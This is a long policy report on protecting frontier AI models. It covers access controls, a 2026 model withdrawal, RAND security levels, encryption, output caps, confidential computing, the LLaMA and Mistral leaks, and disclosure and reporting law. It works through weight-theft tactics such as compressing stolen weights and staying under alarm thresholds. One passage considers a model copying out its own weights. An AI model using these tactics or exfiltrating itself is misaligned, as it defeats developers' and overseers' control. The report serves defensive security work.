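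Individual accounts do not prevent carelessness. In May 2026 KrebsOnSecurity reported that a contractor for CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had kept a public code repository containing credentials for several highly privileged cloud accounts. An AI developer shouldn't expect its vendors' staff to be more careful than a cybersecurity agency's contractor.

When a cloud company resells access to a model, customers send their requests to the cloud company, which checks their credentials. The developer may see only that a request came from an approved cloud customer. The two companies have to agree on who checks what, or each may assume the other has done it. Both also have to learn of cancellations. If the developer closes a customer's account but the cloud company updates its permission list only once a day, the customer may keep its access through the cloud for up to a day.

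Delegation can also narrow what users can do. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced in August that Mythos 5 was available in Claude Security, the company's code-scanning product, and would soon be in partners' security tools. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* explains that hospitals, banks and utilities will use the model through those tools' interfaces. A well-designed tool might let a hospital check whether a program contains a known type of flaw, but not request a working attack that exploits the flaw. A tool that forwards whatever the user types adds little protection. In either case, the developer depends on the toolmaker to know who the user is.

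### The terms of restricted programmes

Anthropic originally chose the members of Project Glasswing, its programme for Mythos Preview. In June 2026 it added about 150 organisations, looking for those where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. It estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. The announcement does not list these requirements, so outsiders can't tell from it whether partners must give each employee a separate account.

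Organisations apply for access to later models. Anthropic now offers Mythos 5.2 through one verification programme for security teams and another for life scientists. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page updated in October 2026, describes three levels of access for security work, open to customers with paid plans, linked cloud accounts or accounts on third-party platforms. An organisation applies once, describes its work and declares that it has the security controls for the level it wants. The organisation's administrators can then assign places to individual users.

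| Route | Who qualifies | What Anthropic checks | Who chooses the users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, as expanded in June 2026 | Organisations whose code many people depend on | Security requirements, not listed in the announcement | Not stated in the announcement |
| Cyber Verification Program, organisations | Security teams | Details of the organisation and the applicant | The organisation's administrators |
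| Cyber Verification Program, individuals | Independent researchers, software maintainers and people who hunt bugs for rewards | The applicant's details | The applicant is the only user, and can get only the level called Defense |

The person who applies for access may be the only one whose identity Anthropic checks directly. Techzine reported in June that Anthropic's identity checks could involve a scan of a government document, a photo or video, and measurements of the user's face. But the policy exempted business customers, including those whose programs call the models directly. An engineer at a large approved organisation may therefore never have shown Anthropic any identification, in which case Anthropic relies on the administrator who added the engineer.

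Anthropic's data retention rules are looser for Mythos 5.2 than they were for less capable models. An earlier version of the programme, which covered those models, required every participant to let Anthropic retain data, so customers with an agreement that it would retain nothing had to set up a separate workspace. With Mythos 5.2, eligible customers who already have such an agreement can keep it for now.

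*Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes Anthropic's plan to close this gap by combining zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. The customer stores the prompts and answers on its own systems, and Anthropic's software inspects them there. That should satisfy a bank that can't let its code leave its own systems. However, an intruder who took over the bank's network might be able to tamper with the records, which would be harder if Anthropic held them.

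OpenAI began restricting cyber models at about the same time as Anthropic. AppSec Santa (2026), a website about security tools, reports that on 30 April OpenAI limited its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders under a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI has since limited access to the cyber features of GPT-6 Astra as well, and Google restricted the release of Gemini 4 Argon. Restricted access can range from a hand-picked list of partners to a form that thousands of people fill in. To compare the protection, a customer would need to know whether each company verifies individual users or only their employer, and whether it can see what those users ask.

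### The withdrawal of June 2026

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received a US government order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It disagreed that this justified a recall, but complied. The Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* reports that within hours Claude's home page showed one of the models as unavailable.

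Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reported at 12:25 that night that Anthropic had disabled all access. The withdrawal therefore took about seven hours at most, including the time Anthropic's managers and lawyers needed to decide what to do. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) confirmed the next day that the company had shut off both models for all customers. Anthropic had said that hundreds of millions of people were affected.

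The order concerned only foreign nationals, but Techzine explains that Anthropic had no immediate way to verify users' identities, so it had to remove the models for everyone. Anthropic could switch off a model quickly, but not for only some nationalities. A provider can revoke access for a particular group only if it has already collected the information needed to identify that group's members.

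This harmed legitimate users. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reported that commercial and international customers still had no access ten days later. Anthropic eventually restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations with the government's approval. IBTimes UK also claims that some US partners kept Mythos Preview throughout. That is possible, since the order named Mythos 5 and Anthropic said its other models were unaffected. However, the article contradicts itself about what the partners lost.

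Seven hours is a reasonable upper estimate of how long a large provider needs to withdraw a model once it has decided to. Discovering that access needs to be revoked can take much longer, as it reportedly did with Mythos Preview in April and with xAI's first leaked key. The withdrawal also could not have affected any copy of the weights outside Anthropic's control.

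## Protecting stored weights and copies given to others

A developer can't disable a stolen copy of its weights, so it has to prevent the copying. Because some intruders may already know which machine holds the weights, the protections should not depend on keeping its location secret.

### RAND's five levels

The usual scale for judging these protections comes from RAND's 2024 study. Its researchers interviewed about 30 experts from government, industry and AI companies, listed 38 ways of stealing weights, and estimated which of the five grades of attacker could carry out each one. They described five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each intended to stop attackers of the matching grade. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

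| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds for weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Only relevant groups of employees have access, and the system logs it |
| SL2 | Professionals making untargeted or moderate attempts | Weights stay on servers in encrypted form, and a separate system manages the keys |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | A few central copies, interfaces that make copying hard, approval by more than one person |
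| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading states | Separate machines for the weights, hardware limits on output, processing inside protected hardware |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by those states | A completely isolated network except for production use, supervised access for everyone |

From SL3 upwards, RAND wants a strong outside team to attack the system after being given its design documents, its code and employee credentials. Hiding where the weights are stored can't help a developer pass this test, because the testers can look up where everything is. At SL4, RAND does tell the developer to treat details of its weight security as sensitive, but that is one item in a long list.

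RAND also asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts only if it should hold after all the others have failed. Testers attack each layer separately and count the failure of any one layer as a failure of the whole system.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. They disagreed so much about the top two levels that some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

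*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to turn the top level, SL5, into detailed requirements. It is a draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, although according to the draft this doesn't imply that they endorse all of it.

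The draft is mainly meant for a company that uses its best model internally to automate AI research, so it requires a network with no outside connections. A restricted model that hundreds of organisations call over the internet can't meet that requirement. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have adapted RAND's framework differently, with five levels of their own for protecting research secrets.

### Fewer copies and fewer people

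People copy weights for ordinary reasons. A researcher wants a copy near her experiment, an engineer keeps one in case an update fails, and a new data centre needs its own. If an intruder has a 1 per cent chance of reaching any given copy in a year, independently of the others, the chance of the intruder reaching at least one is about 3 per cent with three copies and 26 per cent with 30.

At SL3, RAND wants developers to keep weights in a small number of central places, where employees can't freely make copies. Setting up a full new copy would require approval from several people, including a senior executive. This measure depends on the developer knowing about every copy, because an intruder could steal a forgotten backup instead of the well-guarded original. A popular hosted model also needs its weights in the memory of many machines at once, which limits how far the developer can reduce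 the number of copies.

Least privilege is the rule that each person or program gets only the access its work requires. RAND suggests at SL3 no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights, and no more than 50 should have direct access on an isolated network. Another 100 could run their own code on the weights with a limit on output. Some experts thought weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

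Better software could make this argument less important, because most people who work with a model don't need to read its weights. Shah and colleagues want interfaces that let researchers do standard machine-learning work on a model without having a copy of its weights. For example, a researcher might submit text and get an answer, or submit training data to improve a model that stays on the server. Google DeepMind could then concentrate on making those interfaces hard to abuse.

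Such interfaces are easy to get wrong. RAND points out that even a function that returns one weight at a time can expose them all, because a program can call it repeatedly. Many popular tools for debugging models and studying their internals also need full access, so a strict rule would stop some useful research, including safety research.

Shah and colleagues treat an AI model that might act against its developer's wishes as an untrusted insider, and restrict and monitor its access. Thiergart and colleagues also count a model that tries to copy its own weights out as an insider threat, though their draft has no measures specifically for it. Hiding where the weights are stored would probably do little to stop such a model, since a model that helps engineers maintain the data centre may have to read the configuration files.

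Least privilege reduces the number of dangerous accounts, but it doesn't stop someone who has one from misusing it. Suppose that 20 people can each copy the weights alone, and that each has an independent 1 per cent chance in a year of turning dishonest or losing control of their account. The chance that this happens to at least one of them is about 18 per cent. If copying requires two of the 20 to agree, it would have to happen to at least two of them in the same year, and the chance of that is about 1.7 per cent.

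Requiring two people to approve an action stops a lone insider, and also an outsider who has taken over one employee's account. Thiergart and colleagues would require two-person approval for operations on the weights and on the keys that protect them, with at least one approver from the most thoroughly vetted group. RAND stresses that the rule has to cover every route to the weights. If an engineer can force a change through in an emergency, or open the file directly with another tool, an intruder will do the same.

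The calculation also assumes that the two people fail independently. They may not fail independently if they are friends, use the same infected software, or approve each other's requests without reading them. Rotating the pairs makes collusion harder, but a state can still bribe or threaten two people. RAND adds that a recruiter doesn't have to admit to working for a foreign government. An employee who thinks AI companies are too secretive might help someone who claims to be a campaigner for openness.

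### Encryption and separate keys

Encryption loses the least protection when an intruder knows where the weights are stored. Suppose the provider of heron-2 keeps the encrypted weights on one system and the key on another, with different staff in charge of each. A burglar who knows the building, room and rack could steal the disks but could not run the model without the key.

If only the key has leaked, the provider can encrypt the weights again under a new key before anyone takes them. If a thief already has the encrypted file, changing the key doesn't protect that copy, because the old key still opens it.

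Encryption protects the weights only if an intruder can't get the key. Someone who takes over the key system, or any machine it trusts, can get it. At SL5, RAND wants no alternative way to retrieve a key, which closes a possible back door for attackers but could also leave the owner unable to open its own copy after a mistake.

A bigger limitation of encryption is that computers can't run a model on encrypted weights at a practical speed. A machine running heron-2 normally decrypts the weights into memory, where anyone with full control of that machine can read them. Since a hosted model answers requests all day, its weights are always readable in some machine's memory. Encryption therefore protects against burglars and people tapping cables much better than against an administrator of the running service or an intruder with an administrator's powers.

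### Limits on outgoing data

An intruder who can read the weights over a network still has to send them out, and they are large. A model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 TB, which is 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, and

time to send = size in bits ÷ bits per second.

Transferring 2 terabytes takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and about 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second.

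The slower connection gives the developer 18.5 days to notice the theft before it is complete, but the thief will still succeed if nobody is watching.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, use a simple model of this race. If the defender has a fixed chance *p* of noticing the theft each day, and the transfer takes *T* days, the thief succeeds with probability

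(1 − *p*)<sup>*T*</sup>.

If *p* is 5 per cent, the thief who needs 18.5 days has a 39 per cent chance of finishing. If *p* is zero, the chance is 100 per cent, however slow the connection is.

Compressing stolen weights lets a thief transfer them faster, which leaves defenders less time to stop the theft. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief will keep only four bits of each weight, since models still work reasonably well at that precision. This would shrink a 16-bit model to a quarter of its size. Brown and colleagues went further by allowing for some retraining after the theft, which costs far less than training a model from scratch. They report compressing a small public model 16-fold with little loss of performance.

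| Size of the file | Time at 10 gigabits a second | Time at 10 megabits a second | Chance of finishing unnoticed at the slower speed, if *p* is 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TB | 27 minutes | 18.5 days | 39 per cent |
| 500 GB (a quarter) | 7 minutes | 4.6 days | 79 per cent |
| 125 GB (a sixteenth) | Under 2 minutes | 28 hours | 94 per cent |

The last row is the least certain. Brown and colleagues tested the performance of compressed models at only two sizes, 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model lost more performance, but they also had much less data for retraining it. Some of their other measurements suggest that big models may compress better than small ones. RAND recommends that developers allow for such surprises by setting their limits as if the weights were at most a tenth of their actual size.

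Assuming a fixed daily chance of detection also favours the defender, because smaller daily transfers look more like ordinary traffic. At one megabit per second, the full 2 TB takes 185 days, but if the slower rate cuts the daily chance of detection from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the thief's chance of finishing rises from 39 to 83 per cent. An alarm that reacts only to sudden large transfers would miss this theft. To catch it, the developer would have to total the outgoing data over months, across all accounts and connections.

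A strict enough limit on outgoing data can protect a model's weights without anyone watching, if stealing them would take so long that the model would be worthless by the end. Thiergart and colleagues would therefore keep the weights in an enclosed part of the network and have hardware cap everything that leaves it, so that the cap holds even when an attack goes undetected. RAND's SL4 also has a hardware limit on total output, for example 5 per cent of the size of the weights per year. For a 2 TB model, that is 100 GB a year, so sending out the whole file would take 20 years. A version compressed to 125 GB would take only 15 months, so the limit has to be based on the smallest useful file.

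A limit this strict is hard to keep while serving paying customers. A cap of 100 GB a year allows about 3,200 bytes a second, or roughly 800 tokens a second at four bytes each. Sixteen busy customer programs, each receiving 50 tokens a second, would use the entire allowance. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to be sent out. That condition is more plausible for internal research than for a model with 200 customer organisations.

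The provider can use less of its allowance by sending only final answers, not the model's intermediate reasoning. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that text generally compresses much better than weights, so compressing the answers lets the provider set a tighter limit. It also suggests having the most capable model give only very short answers to questions from a weaker model, which then writes the full text for the customer. This would leave a thief very little capacity for sending out the stronger model's weights.

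An intruder could also smuggle weights out by hiding them in answers that look ordinary. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking whether the model could plausibly have produced each answer, so that the intruder either gets caught or has to send the data more slowly. The guarantee depends on assumptions about cryptography and about which parts of the system the developer can trust. It also only limits how fast weights can leak, so someone still has to decide what rate is acceptable.

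RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate users. Judging by the arithmetic, the two sides may have had different services in mind. Output limits don't stop someone from walking out with a disk, so the developer also has to control who enters the room and what they carry. Thiergart and colleagues require two authorised people to be present at all times and use encrypted disks for transfers above the cap.

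### Processing inside protected hardware

Confidential computing addresses the main weakness of encryption by having the processor decrypt the weights only inside a protected area that the machine's operating system and administrators can't read. The owner needs attestation to verify that the machine requesting the key has such a processor and is running the right software.

Suppose a server is starting up to run heron-2. Its processor calculates a fingerprint of the software it is loading and signs the fingerprint with a private key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The key system checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software. If both checks succeed, it sends the decryption key in a form that only this processor can open. An intruder who has altered the software produces a different fingerprint and gets no key.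 Someone who has copied the encrypted file onto an ordinary computer can't produce a valid signature.

Attestation protects the weights only if the chip has no serious flaw, the manufacturer is honest, and the approved software doesn't leak them. Attestation shows which program is running, so an approved program with a bug will still pass the check. Thiergart and colleagues also worry about attacks that combine several permitted operations to extract data, which current chips can't prevent.

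Confidential computing has other gaps too. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on a separate processor in the same machine to isolate memory and check code, so that processor also has to be secure. Chip makers generally don't claim to protect against an attacker who can physically tamper with the hardware, and someone who altered the chip in the factory could bypass all the other protections. Confidential computing should therefore stop most criminals and dishonest administrators, but a state that can intercept shipments or place people at a supplier may still get through.

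Thiergart and colleagues want chips that control access to their own memory, encrypt their links to each other and resist tampering. New hardware features take years to develop, so they urge AI companies to influence chip makers' plans early. In 2024, RAND had already found overwhelming agreement among its experts that confidential computing was a valuable next step, though it was not yet ready for production use.

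*AI Security Priorities* reports that more than 20 experts ranked confidential computing fourth by importance among the priorities for AI security in 2026, and a tamper-proof module for storing weights eighth. RAND had suggested a similar module, based on the devices that banks use to hold cryptographic keys. These devices use a key on request but don't release it. A weight module would likewise accept an input, run the model and return the answer, but would have no command that outputs the weights.

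The rankings reflect what the experts considered important, not whether anyone can build the module at a reasonable price. It would have to run as fast as today's AI chips and keep working through frequent changes in how models work. Bank modules have a much easier task, because keys are tiny and the calculations rarely change. Some of the agenda's authors work for a company that sells security testing and audits, but the disclosure statement doesn't list the hardware proposals among those that match the company's services.

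### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

All these measures depend on the developer controlling the machines. If it sends the weights to a customer or research partner, the recipient controls that copy, and the developer's restrictions on staff, approval requirements and limits on outgoing data no longer apply to it.

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. It offered the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, where anyone could download them. Meta told reporters that some people had tried to get around the approval process. It did not publicly identify the person responsible.

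The second leak came from a customer of the French company Mistral. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and people who tried it noticed that it closely resembled Mistral's own models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on the social network X that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. He described it as a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model.

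Mensch's account makes clear that the Mistral copy came through a legitimate recipient. The LLaMA copy most likely did too, although Meta's remark leaves open the possibility that somebody obtained approval dishonestly. Neither a secret storage address nor a login would have prevented these leaks, because Meta and Mistral had deliberately delivered the files to recipients who were entitled to log in. The largest LLaMA model took up about 130 GB at two bytes per parameter, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

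The surest way to prevent leaks from customers is to give them hosted access instead of a copy of the weights. Some customers can't accept that, for example because their data may not leave their own network. The developer can then give each of them a copy with a different watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that identifies the recipient. Brown and colleagues tested watermarks for tracing stolen weights and found them cheap and reasonably robust. A watermark may discourage a customer's employee from sharing the file and help the developer prove where a leaked copy came from, but it can't undo the leak.

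Protected hardware offers more protection in principle, because the developer could send a customer encrypted weights that only an approved processor will decrypt. The customer could then run the model without being able to read the weights. But the customer has the machine in its own building and can open the case, and chip makers do not claim to protect against that kind of attack. This approach therefore suits a customer that the developer trusts as an organisation but whose employees might be careless, and is much less suitable for one that might want to steal the model.

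### The record of confirmed theft

RAND wrote in 2024 that leading models had already leaked irretrievably once, or arguably twice, citing press reports on LLaMA and Mistral. Bengio and colleagues, however, wrote that no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. The two statements are compatible if theft means taking weights from a developer's systems without permission. In the Mistral case, and probably with LLaMA, the leaker had received the file from the developer and broke the terms of access. The distinction matters very little to anyone worried about what people can do with the weights.

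No confirmed theft of this kind appears to have become public in 2026 either. The reports about Claude Mythos Preview in April describe people using a hosted model, and the October intrusion at Anthropic reportedly reached business systems. However, Brown and colleagues cite 2024 work in which researchers recovered a small part of a model, its exact final layer, just by sending it requests.

This record is weak evidence that weights are safe. Several national security experts told RAND that the public never learns of the vast majority of well-funded state attacks they know about, and most intrusions by such groups last for years before anyone discovers them. A developer that discovered a theft might also prefer not to announce it. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks became known because somebody posted the files publicly, and a government that stole weights for its own use would have no reason to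 post them.

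## Which deployment details to publish and which to withhold

Even if a developer's controls work against intruders who know where the model is, the developer still has to decide which deployment details to publish. Publishing every detail would save attackers some effort and bring the public little benefit, but if the developer publishes nothing, customers and governments have only its word that the controls exist.

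### Nine details, one by one

Whether to publish a detail depends on how many people already know it, whether the owner can change it after a leak, what an attacker gains from it, and what the public loses if the owner keeps it secret.

| Detail | Who knows it | Can the owner change it? | What an attacker gains | What the public loses through secrecy | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model name | Staff, customers, vendors | Easily before launch | A target, and a start on guessing the identifier | Knowledge that the model exists | Publish at launch |
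| Endpoint | Every customer's programmers | Yes, but customers must change their programs | Somewhere to send requests | Very little | Give it to customers and assume that others know it |
| Storage path of the weights | A small infrastructure team | With some effort | Less searching after a break-in | Nothing | Withhold |
| Data-centre site | Builders, suppliers, power companies, neighbours | No | A place to burgle, and staff to bribe | A say over power, water and noise | Publish the site, but not which models are there |
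| List of partners | The developer and the partners | No | People to deceive, and accounts with relaxed safeguards | Knowledge of who has a powerful tool | Publish numbers and sectors, name partners that agree, and give regulators the full list |
| Security architecture | Security staff, auditors, cloud providers | Slowly | Less time spent exploring | Most of its means of judging the protection | Publish the design and withhold the settings |
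| Detection thresholds | A few security staff | Within minutes | A way to avoid the alarm | Little, if auditors can test them | Withhold, and vary them |
| Unrepaired weaknesses | The finder and the repair team | By repairing them | A way in | A warning, and pressure on the owner | Withhold until the repair or a deadline, then publish |
| Keys | Ideally one holder each | Yes, at once | Access | Nothing | Never publish |

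The recommendations and the entries on what the public loses are the author's judgement. Few specialists would dispute the recommendations on keys, thresholds and unrepaired weaknesses, which follow long-standing practice in computer security. The recommendations on data centres and partners are more debatable.

A data centre that draws hundreds of megawatts needs planning permission, power lines and a large construction crew, and anyone can buy satellite photographs of it. Keeping the site secret would deny neighbours a say and keep out very few intruders. It is more useful to withhold which building holds which model. If a developer has ten sites and keeps a restricted model's weights at one of them, an intruder choosing at random has a one in ten chance of picking the right site, at least until an employee reveals the location.

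In April 2026, Anthropic named eleven members of Project Glasswing and left more than 40 others unnamed. Intruders can use published names to choose whose staff to deceive, and a small software charity probably has weaker defences than a bank. But the public has an interest in knowing who can use a tool that finds flaws in everyone's software. A regulator with the full list could check whether the selection was fair and whether each member met the security requirements, without publishing the names.

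The provider of heron-2 could announce that its architecture requires two people to approve any copy of the weights, uses hardware to limit how much data can leave the network that holds them, and has a gateway that refuses requests by default. It would withhold the approvers' names, the software versions and any temporary exceptions. Attackers would learn that taking over one employee's account is not enough to copy the weights, which might discourage them from trying. If publishing this design would make the system unsafe, the design has a fault that the provider needs to repair.

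### Alarms, repairs and decoys

Detection thresholds are a good example of details worth keeping secret. If an alarm goes off when an account sends out more than 50 GB in a day, a thief who knows the threshold can send 49 GB a day and copy a compressed 500 GB weights file in 11 days without triggering the alarm.

Now suppose the thief knows only that the threshold is somewhere between 1 and 100 GB, with every value equally likely. Sending 49 GB a day then has a 48 per cent chance of triggering the alarm. Sending 10 GB a day cuts this to 9 per cent, but the theft takes 50 days, and something else may expose the thief in that time. The provider can also change the threshold every week without inconveniencing customers.

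A hard limit doesn't need this kind of secrecy. If the hardware lets out only 100 GB a year, a thief who knows the figure still can't exceed it.

Keeping an unrepaired flaw secret is useful for a limited time. Security researchers commonly give the owner 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. The provider of a hosted model may need less time, because it can fix its own servers without waiting for customers to install anything. A flaw in shared software such as LiteLLM takes longer to fix everywhere, since thousands of other companies have to update their copies. In either case, a deadline keeps pressure on the owner to fix the flaw.

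Besides the fake model identifiers described earlier, a provider can use decoy files to protect stored weights. It could put nine fake files beside the real one and set an alarm to go off when anyone opens a fake. This works only if an intruder can't tell the fake files from the real one.

Fake weight files need plausible names and dates, and they need to be the same size as the real file. If each fake were 2 GB and the real file were 2 TB, a list of file sizes would reveal which files are fake. The real file's contents are easy to imitate, because well-encrypted weights look like random bytes.

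Imitating how servers use the real file is harder. Servers read it whenever they start up, but nothing reads the fakes, and an intruder who can see the access records will notice the difference. The provider could have a program read the fakes regularly, but would have to exempt that program from the alarm. An intruder who took over the program could then open the fakes unnoticed.

A decoy's alarm also needs a prompt response. If the alarm goes to a mailbox that staff read on weekday mornings, a thief who opens a fake on Friday evening has the whole weekend to find and copy the real weights. The alarm should therefore suspend the account automatically or wake somebody up. False alarms also have to be rare. If a backup program touches a decoy once a week and an intruder does so once in two years, staff will see about 104 false alarms for each real one, and they will probably stop investigating.

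The owner can reveal that it uses decoys, as long as it doesn't reveal which files they are. In a 2021 experiment by Kimberly Ferguson-Walter and colleagues, more than 130 professional penetration testers attacked a test network. The researchers varied whether the network contained decoys and whether they warned the testers to expect deception. Decoys combined with a warning hindered the testers most. However, the testers were new to the network, so the result may not apply to an engineer who maintains the weights every day and knows which file is real.

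### What outsiders cannot check

Secrecy makes it hard to tell good security from bad. Two developers might both announce that they encrypt their weights and limit who can copy them, while one allows 20 people to make copies and the other allows 2,000. Customers can't see the difference, so the first developer gets no credit for its inconvenient limit and the second has little reason to tighten its own.

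Publishing the number of people would expose the difference and give attackers almost no useful information. A developer could also safely publish how long it takes to cancel a credential, how many vendor accounts it found still active after a contract ended, and how capable an attacker the testers imitated in its last outside test. If the testers got in, the developer could publish that result after fixing the fault.

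More disclosure about the access to Claude Mythos Preview would help. Outsiders still don't know whether the server failed to check the contractor's permission or the permission was too broad. Other developers could use the answer to look for the same mistake in their vendors' systems, and publishing it should be fairly safe if the responsible company has fixed the problem.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that developers' incentives differ from the public interest and that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. It recommends beginning with broad principles and having regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers apply them. This approach depends heavily on access, because a regulator can't judge whether a developer has followed a principle such as "AI systems should be secure" without seeing what the developer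 did.

The simplest compromise is to show the details in confidence to an auditor or a government. Audits need agreed protocols, because a developer that says it passed an audit may mean that specialists attacked its systems for a month or that somebody read its policies. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked protocols for auditing AI companies seventh by importance and specifications for the most demanding test attacks second by cost-effectiveness. Some of the paper's authors work for a company that sells such services.

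A government that receives deployment details needs staff who can understand them. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's security chapter recommended expanding the responsible safety unit to 100 people, in a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety and Security Chapter*. The government also has to protect the documents. An office that holds full accounts of several developers' defences would be an attractive target for a foreign intelligence service, so it is safer for inspectors to read the most sensitive details at the developer's premises without taking copies.

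### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple lets outsiders inspect the software in Private Cloud Compute, a service it announced in June 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple promises not to keep or read these requests. Users would normally have to trust that promise, but Apple designed the service so that users' phones and independent researchers could check much of it.

Apple records a fingerprint of each version of the server software in a public log that it can add to but can't secretly rewrite. It also publishes the software for researchers to examine. Before a phone sends a request, it obtains an attestation for each available server, which is a hardware-backed record of the software the server has loaded. The phone checks the fingerprints in these attestations against the log and encrypts the request so that only servers running logged software can read it.

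If an intruder loaded a modified version of the server software that copied users' requests, its fingerprint would be missing from the log and phones would not use that server. Apple could add the modified version to the log, but researchers could then find it.

Apple left out the tools that administrators normally use to log in to a running server. A relay run by another company hides each user's internet address, which makes it harder to steer one person's requests to a compromised machine. Researchers can run the server software on a Mac and read the source code of some components, and Apple offers up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws. Apple doesn't need to hide how the service works, because the protection depends on private keys inside the chips.

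Apple is protecting users' data from whoever operates the servers, while the provider of heron-2 would mainly want to protect a model from intruders and unauthorised users. But the provider could use the same method by publishing its gateway software and the program that runs the model, and loading the weights separately in encrypted form. Outsiders could then verify that the gateway refuses requests by default and that the program has no command for exporting weights.

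They could not verify the list of permissions as easily, because it changes as people come and go. If the contractor's permissions in April were too broad, a gateway running attested software would still have let the group in. Apple's policy of not keeping requests would also make misuse harder to investigate. The provider could instead keep logs and publish the code that creates them, so that customers know exactly what the logs contain.

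This also depends on competent people examining the software. The public log ensures that everyone can inspect the same version, but it doesn't ensure that anyone has found its flaws.

### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union all require or encourage developers to describe their security while leaving out sensitive details. They differ in who may see the full version and which incidents developers must report.

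The main publication duty in California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of security for the weights, so a developer could comply with a weak plan that it described honestly.

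A developer may remove information to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. Readers at least learn that a detail exists, which is better than silent omission. But the law doesn't require the developer to routinely send the unredacted framework to the state.

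New York's RAISE Act now follows California's law closely. The legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the original in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026. The amended law (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the security of unreleased weights, while California requires them to describe how they approach it. But New York allows the same redactions, so the published accounts may not differ much.

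*Recital 115* of the EU's AI Act lists unauthorised access, accidental leaks and model theft among the dangers that security should address. Developers of the most advanced models can use the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) to comply with the Act. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a report on each such model by the time they put it on the market, and may redact it only where national security law requires this. They publish a summary if one is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and may leave out anything that would weaken security or reveal sensitive commercial information.

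The three sets of rules treat incidents as follows.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised use, with the weights safe and no serious harm | No report | No report | Probably no incident report, though the model report may need updating |
| Theft of weights, with no injury | No report for the theft alone | No report for the theft alone | Report |
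| Theft of weights that results in death or injury | Report | Report | Report |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred | Five days after learning of the model's involvement, for a serious cybersecurity breach |

California and New York define a critical safety incident in the same words. Accessing, copying or changing a model's weights without authorisation counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Both laws define a weight as a numerical parameter, so on the most natural reading, sending requests to a hosted model is not accessing its weights.

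Unauthorised use would therefore require a report only if it led to another kind of listed incident, such as harm from a catastrophic risk. That means an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, in which the model did one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. A cyberattack counts only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight. If an intruder closely directed heron-2 in an attack on hospitals, the provider might have no duty to report it under this heading, however great the damage.

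Going by the public accounts, neither the Mythos Preview access nor a foreign state's theft of the weights would have met this definition, unless the theft led to someone being hurt or to another listed incident. The original New York law was broader. It listed unauthorised use of a frontier model as a reportable incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amendment replaced that definition with California's, although the office responsible for the law may consider additional reporting requirements.

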